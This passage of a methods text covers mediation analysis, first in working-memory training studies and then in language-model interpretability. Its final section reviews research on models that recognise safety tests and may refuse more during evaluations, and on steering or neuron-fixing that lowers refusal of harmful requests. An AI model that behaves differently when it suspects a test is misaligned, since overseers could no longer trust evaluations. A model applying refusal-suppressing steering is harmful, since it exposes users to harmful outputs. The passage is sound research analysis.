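Cognitive training is a natural application because its promoters claim to improve abilities rather than test scores. Much of the research concerns working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Many researchers hoped that training working memory would also improve fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, because the two are strongly correlated.

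*Hundred Days of Cognitive Training Enhance Broad Cognitive Abilities in Adulthood* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger, 2010) provides some of the best evidence for this. In Germany, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 and 103 aged 65 to 80 practised twelve tasks for an hour a day over about 100 days. Six tasks involved perceptual speed, three involved working memory and three involved episodic memory (memory for particular items or events). Control groups of 44 younger and 39 older adults, similar in age and education, took the tests before and after but did not train.

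Schmiedek and colleagues tested whether abilities had improved by giving everyone several unpractised tests of each ability and estimating the gains in the common factors. They required loadings and intercepts to be equal across groups and occasions. The table shows how much more the training groups gained than the controls, in standard deviations.

| Factor | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
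| Working memory, on tasks similar to the practised ones | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Episodic memory | 0.52 | 0.09 |

Gains on the practised working memory tasks were much larger, between 0.90 and 1.46. The perceptual speed factor showed no reliable gain. Schmiedek and colleagues could not estimate a factor for another set of working memory tasks, less similar to the practised ones, because those tasks did not meet the requirements for invariance.

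The reasoning result is the most interesting because the nine reasoning tasks had little in common with the practised ones. Among younger adults, the gains were 0.13 on verbal, 0.33 on numerical and 0.38 on figural problems. If the three kinds of problem had similar loadings, the structural model would require similar gains. But the reported statistics imply standard errors of about 0.12 to 0.14, so chance could easily produce this spread. The data are compatible with both a general gain in reasoning and a gain that left verbal reasoning unchanged.

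The working memory factor is less convincing. Its three tasks used the same procedures as the practised tasks but with different content, such as animals instead of letters. Most of the younger adults' gain came from one task (0.42, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 on the other two), while most of the older adults' gain came from a different one.

Because the controls did nothing between the tests, greater motivation could also explain some of the gains. Schmiedek and colleagues reply that gains correlated more strongly within abilities than between them. Gains on the new episodic memory tasks had a correlation of 0.58 with gains on the practised episodic memory tasks, but only 0.25 with gains in working memory. The lack of a general gain in speed also counts against a simple motivational explanation.

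The effects seem to have lasted. *Younger adults show long-term effects of cognitive training on broad cognitive abilities* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger, 2014) describes a two-year follow-up. According to *Training Working Memory for 100 Days*, a summary of the project, the younger adults' lasting gains were in reasoning and episodic memory.

### What correlated gains can show

Correlations between gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because nobody randomly assigned people to gain more or less from training. They have the same problem as the link between confidence and employment in the job-search trial.

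In *Evaluating the relationship between change in performance on training tasks and on untrained outcomes*, Zelinski, Peters and colleagues (2014) tried to improve on simple correlations by adjusting for earlier scores and comparing the trained group with controls. They analysed a trial that randomly assigned 487 people aged 65 to 93 to 40 hours of listening exercises or educational programmes. They counted a correlation as evidence of transfer only if it appeared in the trained group and not among controls.

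Gains in remembering sequences of syllables were associated with gains in recalling difficult lists, recalling stories and working memory. Gains in distinguishing sounds quickly were associated with gains on only one list-memory measure. Zelinski and colleagues concluded that transfer depends on how much the trained and untrained tasks overlap. These associations are some evidence for transfer, but they could arise without a change in a broad capacity.

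They also describe an analysis by McArdle and Prindle of 699 older adults who received training in reasoning and 698 who did not. The training improved reasoning scores, but the relation between gains on trained and untrained measures was no stronger in the trained group. That group alone showed a positive correlation, which an analyst without the comparison group might have mistaken for transfer.

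### Gains from taking a test twice

In *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes*, Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues (2015) found score gains that a common factor could not explain. They randomly assigned 477 psychology students to practise memory tasks, practise speed tasks or do nothing. Practice took 18 sessions over three weeks, and everyone took four intelligence tests before and after.

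All three groups improved by the same amount. Equal loadings across groups and occasions fitted the data well, but equal intercepts did not. Restricting change between occasions to the factor raised the model's chi-square statistic by 112 for one additional degree of freedom.

Their estimates show where the problem lies. The table applies VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's condition to them, comparing the two occasions instead of two arms.

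| Test | Loading | Rise in average score | Rise divided by loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.61 | 1.41 | 2.3 |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.58 | 1.58 | 2.7 |
| Spatial relations | 1.00 | 2.93 | 2.9 |

Three of the four figures in the last column are fairly close, so most of the mismatch comes from abstract reasoning, which hardly improved despite its high loading. Everyone took the odd-numbered questions first and the even-numbered ones later, so harder even-numbered questions may have hidden a real gain in abstract reasoning.

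Estrada and colleagues relate their result to earlier research on retesting. One meta-analysis of 64 studies found a perfect negative correlation between how much scores on a test rose and how strongly that test loaded on general intelligence. A rise in general intelligence would produce a positive correlation. Critics have questioned the meta-analysis's method.

Students who did nothing gained as much as those who practised, so the study shows the effects of retesting rather than training. Because training produced no gain, the study cannot test whether a factor explains training gains, and it does not contradict Schmiedek and colleagues' claim that much longer training improved reasoning. It also shows why a control group is essential, because without one the researchers might have attributed the whole rise in scores to the practice sessions.

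### Two years of working memory training

*Training Working Memory for Two Years* (Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm, 2022) shows the contrast between a capacity and its tests most clearly. German ninth-grade students practised three working memory tasks in about 40 one-hour sessions, held every two weeks. The final sample had 112 trained students and 113 controls. The researchers did not assign students at random, and 43% of the students recruited for training were missing from the final sample, compared with 18% of the controls.

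The trained students gained 2.37 standard deviations more than the controls on a common working memory factor, which is a very large effect. The difference was only 0.08 on a factor for fluid intelligence and −0.10 on one for acquired knowledge, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Watrin and colleagues measured working memory with parallel versions of the tasks that students had practised for two years. The loadings stayed the same after training, but the intercepts changed, so growth in the factor alone could not explain the higher scores. They suggest that students learned to use their existing capacity more efficiently on these tasks. Independent improvements in three skills could also look like a gain in a common factor, since the same students practised all three.

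A mediation analysis would give absurd results if it treated the gain in the factor as an equal gain in working memory capacity. Watrin and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.85 between working memory and fluid intelligence after correction for measurement error. If this reflected only the effect of working memory on intelligence, a factor gain of 2.37 standard deviations should raise intelligence by 2.37 × 0.85 = 2.0 standard deviations. The observed total effect is 0.08, so the direct effect would have to be −1.9, meaning that training severely damages intelligence by some other route. It is much more plausible that the factor gain overstates the gain in capacity, that working memory affects intelligence less than the correlation suggests, or both.

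### Does practice change what a task measures?

One explanation for the lack of transfer is that people stop relying on working memory as they practise. In the n-back task, for example, they must say whether an item matches the one shown n steps earlier. They can do this by recalling the sequence, but they can also learn to respond to whatever feels familiar.

Meiran, Dreisbach and von Bastian (2019), in *Mechanisms of Working Memory Training*, tested whether people in training replace working memory with skills specific to each task. They used data from two earlier studies, one with 197 participants and 20 training sessions, and the other with 143 participants and 12 to 14 sessions. In both, some participants trained on working memory and others on visual search. If task-specific skills were replacing working memory, participants' rank order should gradually change and the task's loading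 on fluid intelligence should fall.

The rank order changed during training, with scores correlating more strongly between neighbouring sessions than between distant ones. But the loadings were broadly stable in one study and tended to rise in the other, reaching about 0.7. Even late in training, fluid intelligence could therefore account for up to half of the reliable variation in performance.

This counts against the simple version of the explanation, though one of the two studies measured fluid intelligence poorly. It also shows why stable loadings are weak evidence of what caused a gain. Intelligent people may learn the tricks of a task faster, so scores still reflect intelligence even though practice has not increased it. *Measurement and structural invariance of cognitive ability tests after computer-based training* (2018) reports a similar pattern among 15,752 applicants for pilot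 training. The amount of preparation predicted their scores, but the structure of the tests did not vary with it.

Meiran and colleagues also question whether working memory causes fluid intelligence. They point out that people's left and right grip strengths correlate above 0.9, yet nobody expects exercising the right hand to strengthen the left very much. Working memory and fluid intelligence could likewise be highly correlated because the same biological factors help both develop, without either one affecting the other.

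### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about what the factors represent. Watrin and colleagues' working memory factor came from practised tasks and showed a gain of 2.37. Schmiedek and colleagues' factor came from similar tasks with new content and showed a gain of about 0.3. Estrada and colleagues' intelligence factor came from tests that nobody had trained on and showed no gain beyond the effect of retesting. This fits the usual finding that gains shrink as tests become less similar to the training.

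The training also differed. Schmiedek and colleagues' participants practised twelve varied tasks for about 100 hours, compared with 40 hours on three tasks in Watrin and colleagues' study. Age may matter too, since only the younger adults in Schmiedek and colleagues' study improved in reasoning, although Watrin and colleagues' students were even younger and did not improve.

The two studies' results on reasoning itself may be consistent. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.30 for Schmiedek and colleagues' younger adults and −0.17 to 0.33 for Watrin and colleagues' students, so a true gain of 0.15 would be compatible with both. Watrin and colleagues' results are good evidence against a large effect on intelligence, but they do little to rule out a small one.

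Researchers also apply different standards to invariance, so a reader cannot assume that "acceptable fit" means the same thing in two studies. Schmiedek and colleagues accepted a model of working memory whose root mean square error of approximation, a common measure of misfit, was 0.10. Estrada and colleagues rejected a model with a value of 0.103, mainly because it fitted much worse than the less restrictive model before it. Schmiedek and colleagues' model did fit better on another common index (0.95 against 0.905, where higher is better).

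The measured benefit of training seems to depend heavily on the control group. Watrin and colleagues list nine meta-analyses of working memory training published between 2016 and 2021. In one, by Sala and colleagues, the average gain was 0.88 on trained tasks, 0.27 on similar tasks and 0.12 on more distant ones. The gain on distant tasks was 0.26 in comparisons with people who did nothing, but −0.01 in comparisons with people who did some other activity (active controls). Two others also found smaller benefits against active controls, one of them at least for nonverbal abilities.

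Schmiedek and colleagues measured their reasoning gain of 0.19 against people who did nothing between the tests, and it is no larger than the average gain that disappears in Sala and colleagues' comparisons with active controls. The much longer training and the pattern across abilities are reasons to take the gain more seriously than most. A randomised trial of similar length, with an equally demanding activity for the controls and several unpractised tests of each ability, would do more to settle the matter than another short study.

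Researchers who find such a gain would still need to show that improved working memory caused it. Schmiedek and colleagues' results illustrate the difficulty. If the correlation of 0.85 were wholly causal, the younger adults' working memory gain of 0.36 would imply a reasoning gain of 0.31, somewhat above the observed 0.19. The older adults gained almost as much in working memory, which would imply a reasoning gain of 0.26, but their reasoning did not improve.

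## Is a mediator inside a neural network a measured one?

Researchers cannot directly measure a person's working memory, so the training studies had to rely on test scores. In a neural network, researchers can record every internal variable exactly, set any of them to a chosen value and run the network again. A mediator made up of these variables is therefore measured. But in many claims about language models, the mediator is a concept such as honesty, belief or awareness of being tested, which researchers cannot measure directly.

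### Activation patching as mediation analysis

A language model takes in a text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It does this in a series of layers, each containing many simple units called neurons and attention heads that copy information from one position in the text to another. The numbers these parts produce for a given text are the model's activations. Activation patching means saving some activations from a run on one text and inserting them into a run on another.

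Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this kind of mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which studied gender bias in GPT-2. One of their texts was "The nurse said that". The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man", and the outcome is the probability that the next word is "he" divided by the probability that it is "she". The treatment raises this ratio from 0.14 (3.1% / 22.4%) to 13.1 (31.5% / 2.4%).

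To find out how much of this change passes through a particular neuron or head, they calculated two effects:

- The natural direct effect: edit the text, but give the mediator the activations it had for the original text.
- The natural indirect effect: keep the original text, but give the mediator the activations it has for the edited text.

This is Pearl's version of the indirect effect, with the treatment kept at its control value. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect if treatment and mediator interact, but they roughly did in GPT-2.

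The effect was also concentrated in a few attention heads. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all 144. Many of the other 134 heads also had an effect, but in the opposite direction.

### Rerunning the same input

Robins and Greenland's experiment, which returns a subject to its state before treatment, is easy to run on a network. The researcher runs the original text and saves M(0), then runs the edited text with M(0) inserted. The output is Y(1, M(0)), which can be observed this way for every text, so no cross-world assumption is needed. Confounding isn't a problem either, because the researcher sets the mediator directly and knows everything else that goes into the calculation.

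Individual counterfactuals are straightforward to compute when the outcome is a next-token probability, which involves no chance. For a longer answer, the model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and later activations depend on earlier picks. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* that a true counterfactual requires rerunning the system under the same randomness. Researchers who want individual counterfactuals for sampled answers therefore also have to fix the random numbers.

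A patched network can also end up in a state that no text would produce. Its output in that state may be a poor guide to how the network normally works. How often the network enters such a state depends on which activations the researcher patches.

### Choosing the causal unit

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the possible mediators, which range from whole layers to single neurons. A whole layer is too large to be informative because later layers work only from its output. Replacing that output at every position therefore transmits the entire effect of the edit, so the layer shows full mediation whatever the model is doing.

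Researchers can test neurons one at a time, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a concept may involve many neurons. With n neurons, there are 2ⁿ possible groups to test. Many researchers therefore look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A direction may match a concept more closely than any single neuron does, but there are infinitely many directions, and finding one requires a classifier or another tool outside the network. Mueller and colleagues call for new kinds of mediator that are easier to interpret without being too hard to find, and for standard tests to compare them.

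They also give an example of why the choice matters. When a model refuses a request, the cause may be an internal representation of toxicity or a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. In either case, a set of activations could carry the whole effect, and patching would measure that effect correctly without showing which of the two the activations represent.

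### A direction that opens its own pathway

Searching for a direction brings a further risk, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate with a small network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The network takes a number x and has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it always equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so the input affects the output only through the third.

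An input of 5 gives activations (5, 0, 5), and an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1). Suppose the activations are patched from the input of 5 into the input of 1, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the inputs, and the patch spreads this difference evenly over the first two units, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction appears to carry the input's effect to the output, although neither of its units does so in normal operation. Replacing the first two units completely gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so their true indirect effect is zero.

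Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to a store, and then John gave some milk to" with the name that has appeared only once, "Mary". Earlier work had shown that some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to pick the other name. Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal in a block of neurons (an MLP) that seemed to play little part in the task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the model adds its output. In each place they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended.

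| What the patch replaces | Fall in the log-odds of the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

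A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP, replacing the activation along a single direction had a large effect, although replacing the whole activation had almost none. Most of that large effect depended on a part of the direction that is disconnected from the output. At least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later, so many such directions are possible. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after its disconnected part was removed.

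Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, object to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test of removing the disconnected part would also reject the third unit in the small network, even though that unit carries the signal. They calculate that patching along what remains of the unit's direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But they don't rescale the remaining direction to unit length, as the definition of a patch requires. Rescaling it brings the output back to 5, and the same is true of the misleading direction. So the test cannot separate the two directions in this network, with or without the rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the coordinates would swap the roles of the two directions.

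Wu and colleagues object that the GPT-2 patch changes 4.2% of answers, which they count as finding nothing. The log-odds can fall by half without changing any answer, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. In their original paper, Makelov and colleagues had already defended using log-odds on the grounds that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

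The two groups agree that the signal is in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the residual stream changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the MLP. A researcher who searched only the MLP and reported only the fall in log-odds would have named the wrong mediator, whatever one calls the MLP direction.

### Probes and features as proxies

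In the GPT-2 task, the order of the names is visible in the text, so researchers know the true value of the mediator for every sentence. They can't look up the true value of honesty or belief, so they usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from activations, on texts they have labelled themselves. They can measure the activations exactly, but the probe's output is only a proxy for the concept.

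A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects. Khorasani and colleagues give the example of a probe that detects a plural subject in "The cats run across the yard". The probe's success doesn't establish that plurality leads the model to predict "run" instead of "runs".

The conditions for two proxies to identify an indirect effect are also hard to meet. If probes serve as W and Z, the text must affect W only through the concept, and Z must carry no further information about the output once the concept is known. But activations carry everything the model uses, including the topic, the vocabulary and the likely answer, and a probe can pick up any of these. Training a second probe on the same activations is unlikely to help because, as with two tests that share a format, whatever misleads the first will probably mislead the second.

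In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) shows how much of a reading can come from vocabulary. A concept vector is the model's average activation on texts about one concept minus its average across all the concepts. Gangloff built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts and used them to pick out texts about each one. A random text about the concept outscored a random other text 72% to 79% of the time. With scores based only on counts of words and word pairs, the figure was 98%. The vectors also reflected how closely related two concepts are, but this pattern disappeared once Gangloff removed what the word counts could explain.

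Another approach is to let an algorithm find the features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features, which researchers then name by looking at the texts that activate them. Like the factors in a factor model, these features summarise how activations vary together. As Mueller and colleagues point out, the evidence they provide is correlational until someone intervenes on them.

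### The bias from imprecise steering

Researchers usually intervene by steering, which means adding a vector to the network's activations. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on texts with the concept and on texts without it. Steering is an encouragement design, with the vector as the encouragement.

Let b be the effect on the outcome of raising the concept by one unit, which earlier examples called γ. Suppose steering raises the concept by α and also changes the outcome by δ through other routes. The outcome then changes by bα + δ. Dividing this by the change in the concept gives:

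(bα + δ) / α = b + δ/α

If b = 0.4, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the outcome rises by 0.30 and the ratio is 0.6 instead of 0.4. For a treatment that raises the concept by 0.5, the estimated indirect effect is then 0.30, while the true effect is 0.20. The error is much larger if the vector barely moves the concept. With α = 0.1 and the same b and δ, the ratio is 1.4.

If the effects are linear, doubling the steering strength doubles both α and δ, so stronger steering does not help separate them. A smooth relationship between steering strength and the outcome is therefore no evidence that the concept causes the change.

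The formula also assumes that the researcher knows α, which usually has to come from a probe. If the probe reads the same direction that the researcher added, its reading rises whether or not the concept changes, just as scores rise when a course teaches the test. If steering raises the reading by 0.5 and changes the outcome by 0.3 without changing the concept, the ratio is again 0.6.

Khorasani and colleagues judge an intervention by whether it changes the target property as intended (completeness) and leaves unrelated properties the same (selectivity). An incomplete intervention has a small α, and an unselective one may have a large δ. These checks are useful, but researchers can test selectivity only for properties they think of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises a related concern about distributed alignment search, which assumes that different concepts occupy separate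 activations. If they overlap, patching one concept also changes another.

Choosing a direction for its effect on the output makes this problem worse, because the search selects for a large bα + δ regardless of how much each term contributes. Khorasani and colleagues' own method moves activations in whichever direction most raises the score of one word relative to another. In the final layer, that direction is just the difference between the two words' output weights. Moving activations this way is effective at changing "is" to "are", but its success is little evidence that the model was using a representation of plurality.

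### What refusal steering changes

Side effects are common. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, cite one study in which a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests, and another in which strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias. They themselves use a sparse autoencoder to break a steering vector into simpler parts. A vector meant to make responses unsafe contained parts related to refusal, and removing those parts changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

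The best-studied case is refusal. Researchers subtract a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Adding this difference to the model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced this effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B by patching activations between steered and unsteered runs. About 10% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect.

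An attention head calculates scores that determine which positions it copies from, and values that determine what it copies. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness on average. Freezing the values reduced its effectiveness by 64%. Steering therefore mostly changes what the heads copy rather than which positions they copy from. If a model normally detects a harmful request partly by attending to particular words, steering may bypass that step.

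They also translated the vector's direct contribution to individual heads into words. Some of the words concerned harm, such as "malignant", and others concerned refusal, such as "forbidding". Both kinds were to be expected, because the prompts used to build the vector differed both in how harmful they were and in whether the model would refuse them. The mixture matters for estimating how far recognising harm leads to refusal, because the vector's effect on recognised harm is α, its direct effect on refusal is part of δ, and the experiments do not separate the two.

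Agreement between methods would not settle this. Cheng and colleagues compared vectors from three methods in two of the models. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction), but they worked through largely the same connections, overlapping by about 90% or more. This is good evidence that the pathway is not an artefact of one method. But if all three vectors affect both harm and refusal, they could share the same bias.

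### Correct answers or likely answers

A vector may also track something that merely accompanies the concept in the training examples. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes and steering vectors for correctness, safety and social bias mostly track how likely the model is to give each answer. They tested this in four Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models by separating these concepts from answer likelihood.

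In one experiment, probes were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify which answer in each pair the model gave the higher probability. Even so, on four-option science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer the highest score 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a baseline that ranked answers by the probability of their wording. This is probably because the model usually gives the correct answer the highest probability, so a probe for likelihood looks like a probe for correctness.

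They also built a steering vector for Gemma-3-4B by subtracting activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones. On new questions, the vector gave a larger probability increase to whichever answer the model already favoured, even when that answer was wrong. With correctness as the mediator, δ was large enough to reverse the result.

However, in every question used to build this vector, the correct answer was also the more likely one, so the construction could not separate correctness from likelihood. A vector built from a balanced set might behave differently. The reversal also does not always occur. On mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved step by step, a probe trained on problems where the correct answer was the most common one picked a correct solution for 79% of test questions, and a probe trained on problems where a wrong answer was more common still did so for 71%.

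How damaging these results are depends on the concept the direction is supposed to represent. If a direction follows likelihood, the claim that it represents truth is in trouble. The direction may still be a reasonable proxy for what the model believes, because the probability the model gives to an answer is arguably part of what belief means.

### Reading a concept without writing it

Gangloff's mathematical vectors fail in a different way. If a vector captures a concept, adding it should make the model write about that concept. Gangloff compared each vector with the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name, in two reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For mathematical concepts, the vector and this direction were nearly at right angles, with cosines between −0.08 and 0.09 in the larger model. For emotions, the average cosine was 0.09, still small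 but several times the typical value for mathematics.

A matching test shows the difference more clearly. Among 12 candidate names, the vector pointed most strongly towards the right one for 78% of emotions and 28% of mathematical concepts, compared with 8% expected by chance. These figures are for the larger model and single-token names.

Steering produced a similar gap between the reading and the text. On prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", Gangloff added a concept's vector, then measured the concept by running the finished text through the unsteered model, so that the added vector could not raise the reading directly. At the highest usable strength, the reading rose by 0.21 standard deviations, but another language model used as a judge detected no more of the concept in the text. Inserting one sentence about the concept raised the reading by only 0.15, and the judge detected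 the change. A researcher who used the reading to estimate α would have concluded that steering moved the concept further than the sentence did.

A network can represent a concept that a particular vector fails to capture. The vectors did not capture whether an object belongs to a mathematical category, such as whether a given group is abelian. But a probe trained on statements about membership distinguished true statements from near misses with an AUC of about 0.98 in the larger model (0.5 is chance). Averaging activations at the object's name in a question, instead of at the end of a text, also gave vectors that captured membership fairly well. A null result from one vector is therefore weak evidence against a concept's role, like a null result from a crude test.

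### When a direction can count as the mediator

The case for treating a direction as a real mediator is strongest when researchers can set the concept by editing the input. In the GPT-2 task, they can swap the names and know exactly how the concept has changed. Makelov and colleagues found the residual-stream direction by searching for an effect on the output, and derived a second direction from the way later attention heads choose between the names. Patching along this second direction lowered the log-odds by 111.5%, and by 106% without its disconnected part. The evidence goes well beyond one successful intervention because the direction also lies between the heads that send the signal and the heads that use it.

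Wu and colleagues defend a general standard of this kind, called interchange intervention accuracy. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, patches activations between many pairs of inputs, and measures how often the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. An accuracy of 100% means the causal model is faithful to the network under the interventions tested. In earlier work on a reasoning task, they obtained about 85%, even on inputs unlike those used to find the direction. They also warn against fitting a direction to a single pair of facts, as Makelov and colleagues did in another experiment, because such a direction may only insert the desired answer.

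The same standard is harder to apply to honesty, because no known edit to a text changes a model's honesty and nothing else. Researchers can get closer by choosing examples that separate honesty from the properties that usually accompany it, as Yu and colleagues did with correctness and likelihood. These would include honest answers that the model is unlikely to give and dishonest ones that it is likely to give. If a direction still tracked honesty across such examples, and steering along it changed the outcome accordingly, there would be much better reason to consider it the mediator than if it had only separated honest from dishonest text.

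## Does evaluation awareness carry the effect of steering on refusal?

Developers test the safety of a language model partly by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and this text sometimes includes a remark that the request looks like a test. If recognising a test makes a model refuse more often, its refusal rate in tests will overstate how safely it responds to real users.

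*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) describes a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which about 3–6% of responses to safety tests mentioned being tested. These responses were 3 to 18 percentage points more likely to be refusals. But a blatantly harmful request may look like a test and also prompt refusal for other reasons. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to the same question, the gap in refusal rates varied widely during training.

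Evaluation awareness is a hidden mediator here. Researchers can read what a model writes about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Two explanations for the effect of steering

Tim Hua and colleagues built a steering vector from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used this method to steer the reasoning model QwQ-32B away from evaluation awareness. Its refusal rate on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models with access to tools, fell from 31.0% without steering to 23.1% with it.

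Steering may have lowered refusal by making the model less aware of being tested. Or the vector may overlap with the activations that produce refusal, in which case it would lower refusal even if awareness stayed the same. The formula for imprecise steering has one term for each of these effects.

A steering vector for evaluation awareness may overlap with a refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines vectors for traits with no explicit connection to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. Feng and colleagues cite it as evidence that such vectors can change how often jailbreaks succeed, because they overlap with a refusal direction. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), the size and sign of the effect of steering test awareness depended on the model and the task.

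Steering lowered the share of AgentHarm responses in which QwQ-32B stated awareness of being tested only from 14.0% to 11.0%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.073). So small a change seems unlikely to explain an eight-point fall in refusal, but unstated awareness may have fallen further, so the model's statements do not settle whether awareness carries the effect.

Choosing an outcome that the vector is unlikely to affect directly can reduce the ambiguity. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (notes about kinds of data) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering towards deployment made the type hints less common. This is better evidence that steering can work through awareness, but it does not show how much of the effect on refusal comes through awareness.

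### Selecting neurons

Feng and colleagues looked for the individual neurons that connect awareness with refusal. QwQ-32B has about 1.77 million neurons of the kind they studied, and they selected from these in three steps:

1. They ran the model five times on 176 harmful AgentHarm tasks, and used another language model to find the sentences in which QwQ-32B suspected a test.
2. For each neuron, they subtracted its average activation in the rest of the reasoning from its average in those sentences, and divided the difference by the standard deviation.
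3. They ranked the neurons by the size of this difference, whether positive or negative, and took the top 1,000 to 30,000.

Only 3 of the 147 sentences contained explicit refusal wording, so the method did not just pick out neurons that respond to refusals. But a sentence that mentions a test often also describes how the model should respond, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two parts.

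They then fixed each selected neuron at its average activity from the rest of the reasoning, both while the model read the request and while it wrote its response. This removes the extra activity that accompanies stated awareness, but it also stops the neuron from responding to anything else. Across the main combinations of models and tests, fixing 5,000 neurons reduced the share of responses that stated awareness from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. Accuracy on three tests of general ability did not fall much.

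As a control, fixing equal numbers of random neurons in the same layers had little effect on stated awareness. This rules out the explanation that disturbing any 5,000 neurons would have done the same, but it does not show that the selected neurons represent awareness in particular. A stricter control would select neurons in the same way for another kind of sentence, such as remarks about law or ethics, and test whether fixing them lowers refusal as much.

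### Refusal in responses that never mention a test

Fixing 10,000 selected neurons lowered refusal on AgentHarm to 22.3%, about the same as steering did. But it left stated awareness at 1.5% of responses, compared with 11.0% under steering. Refusal therefore does not depend mainly on whether the model writes that it is being tested.

Feng and colleagues tested this more directly on SorryBench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Over three runs, they kept only the 1,208 cases in which the model did not mention a test, either in its normal state or with any number of selected neurons fixed. Fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered refusal from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it to 54.5%. The model made no statements of awareness in these cases, so the drop cannot come from removing such statements.

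Fixing only 1,000 neurons made stated awareness much rarer in the experiments overall, but it changed refusal in the same cases by 0.1 points. Similarly, Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

### A probe for unstated awareness

The model might still recognise tests without mentioning them. To measure this, Feng and colleagues built a probe using a method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They ran QwQ-32B on each of 280 texts twice, once followed by the answer "testing" and once by "deployment", and averaged the differences in activations. On 120 new texts, the probe distinguished testing texts from deployment texts with an AUC of 0.81.

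This accuracy is moderate, and the task is somewhat different, because the labels record where a text came from rather than whether the model recognised it as a test. A model may mistake a real request for a test, or a test for a real request.

Fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 4.1 units on sentences that mentioned a test, compared with 0.5 for random neurons. But these sentences contain the words that the selected neurons respond to. Scores on the requests alone, before the model has written anything, are more relevant. These fell by 2.0 units with the selected neurons fixed and by 1.1 with random ones, so over half of the fall may reflect a general disturbance. The difference is statistically clear, but it is weak evidence that the intervention specifically removed awareness.

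### Dividing the fall into three parts

Feng and colleagues then estimated how much of the fall in refusal comes from the selected neurons' output along a refusal direction. In each layer, this direction is the difference between the average activations on requests the model usually refuses and on requests it usually answers.

Let o be the normal output of a block of neurons, Δ the change in that output when the selected neurons are fixed, and r the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. A modified intervention replaces the output with:

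o + Δ − (r · Δ)r

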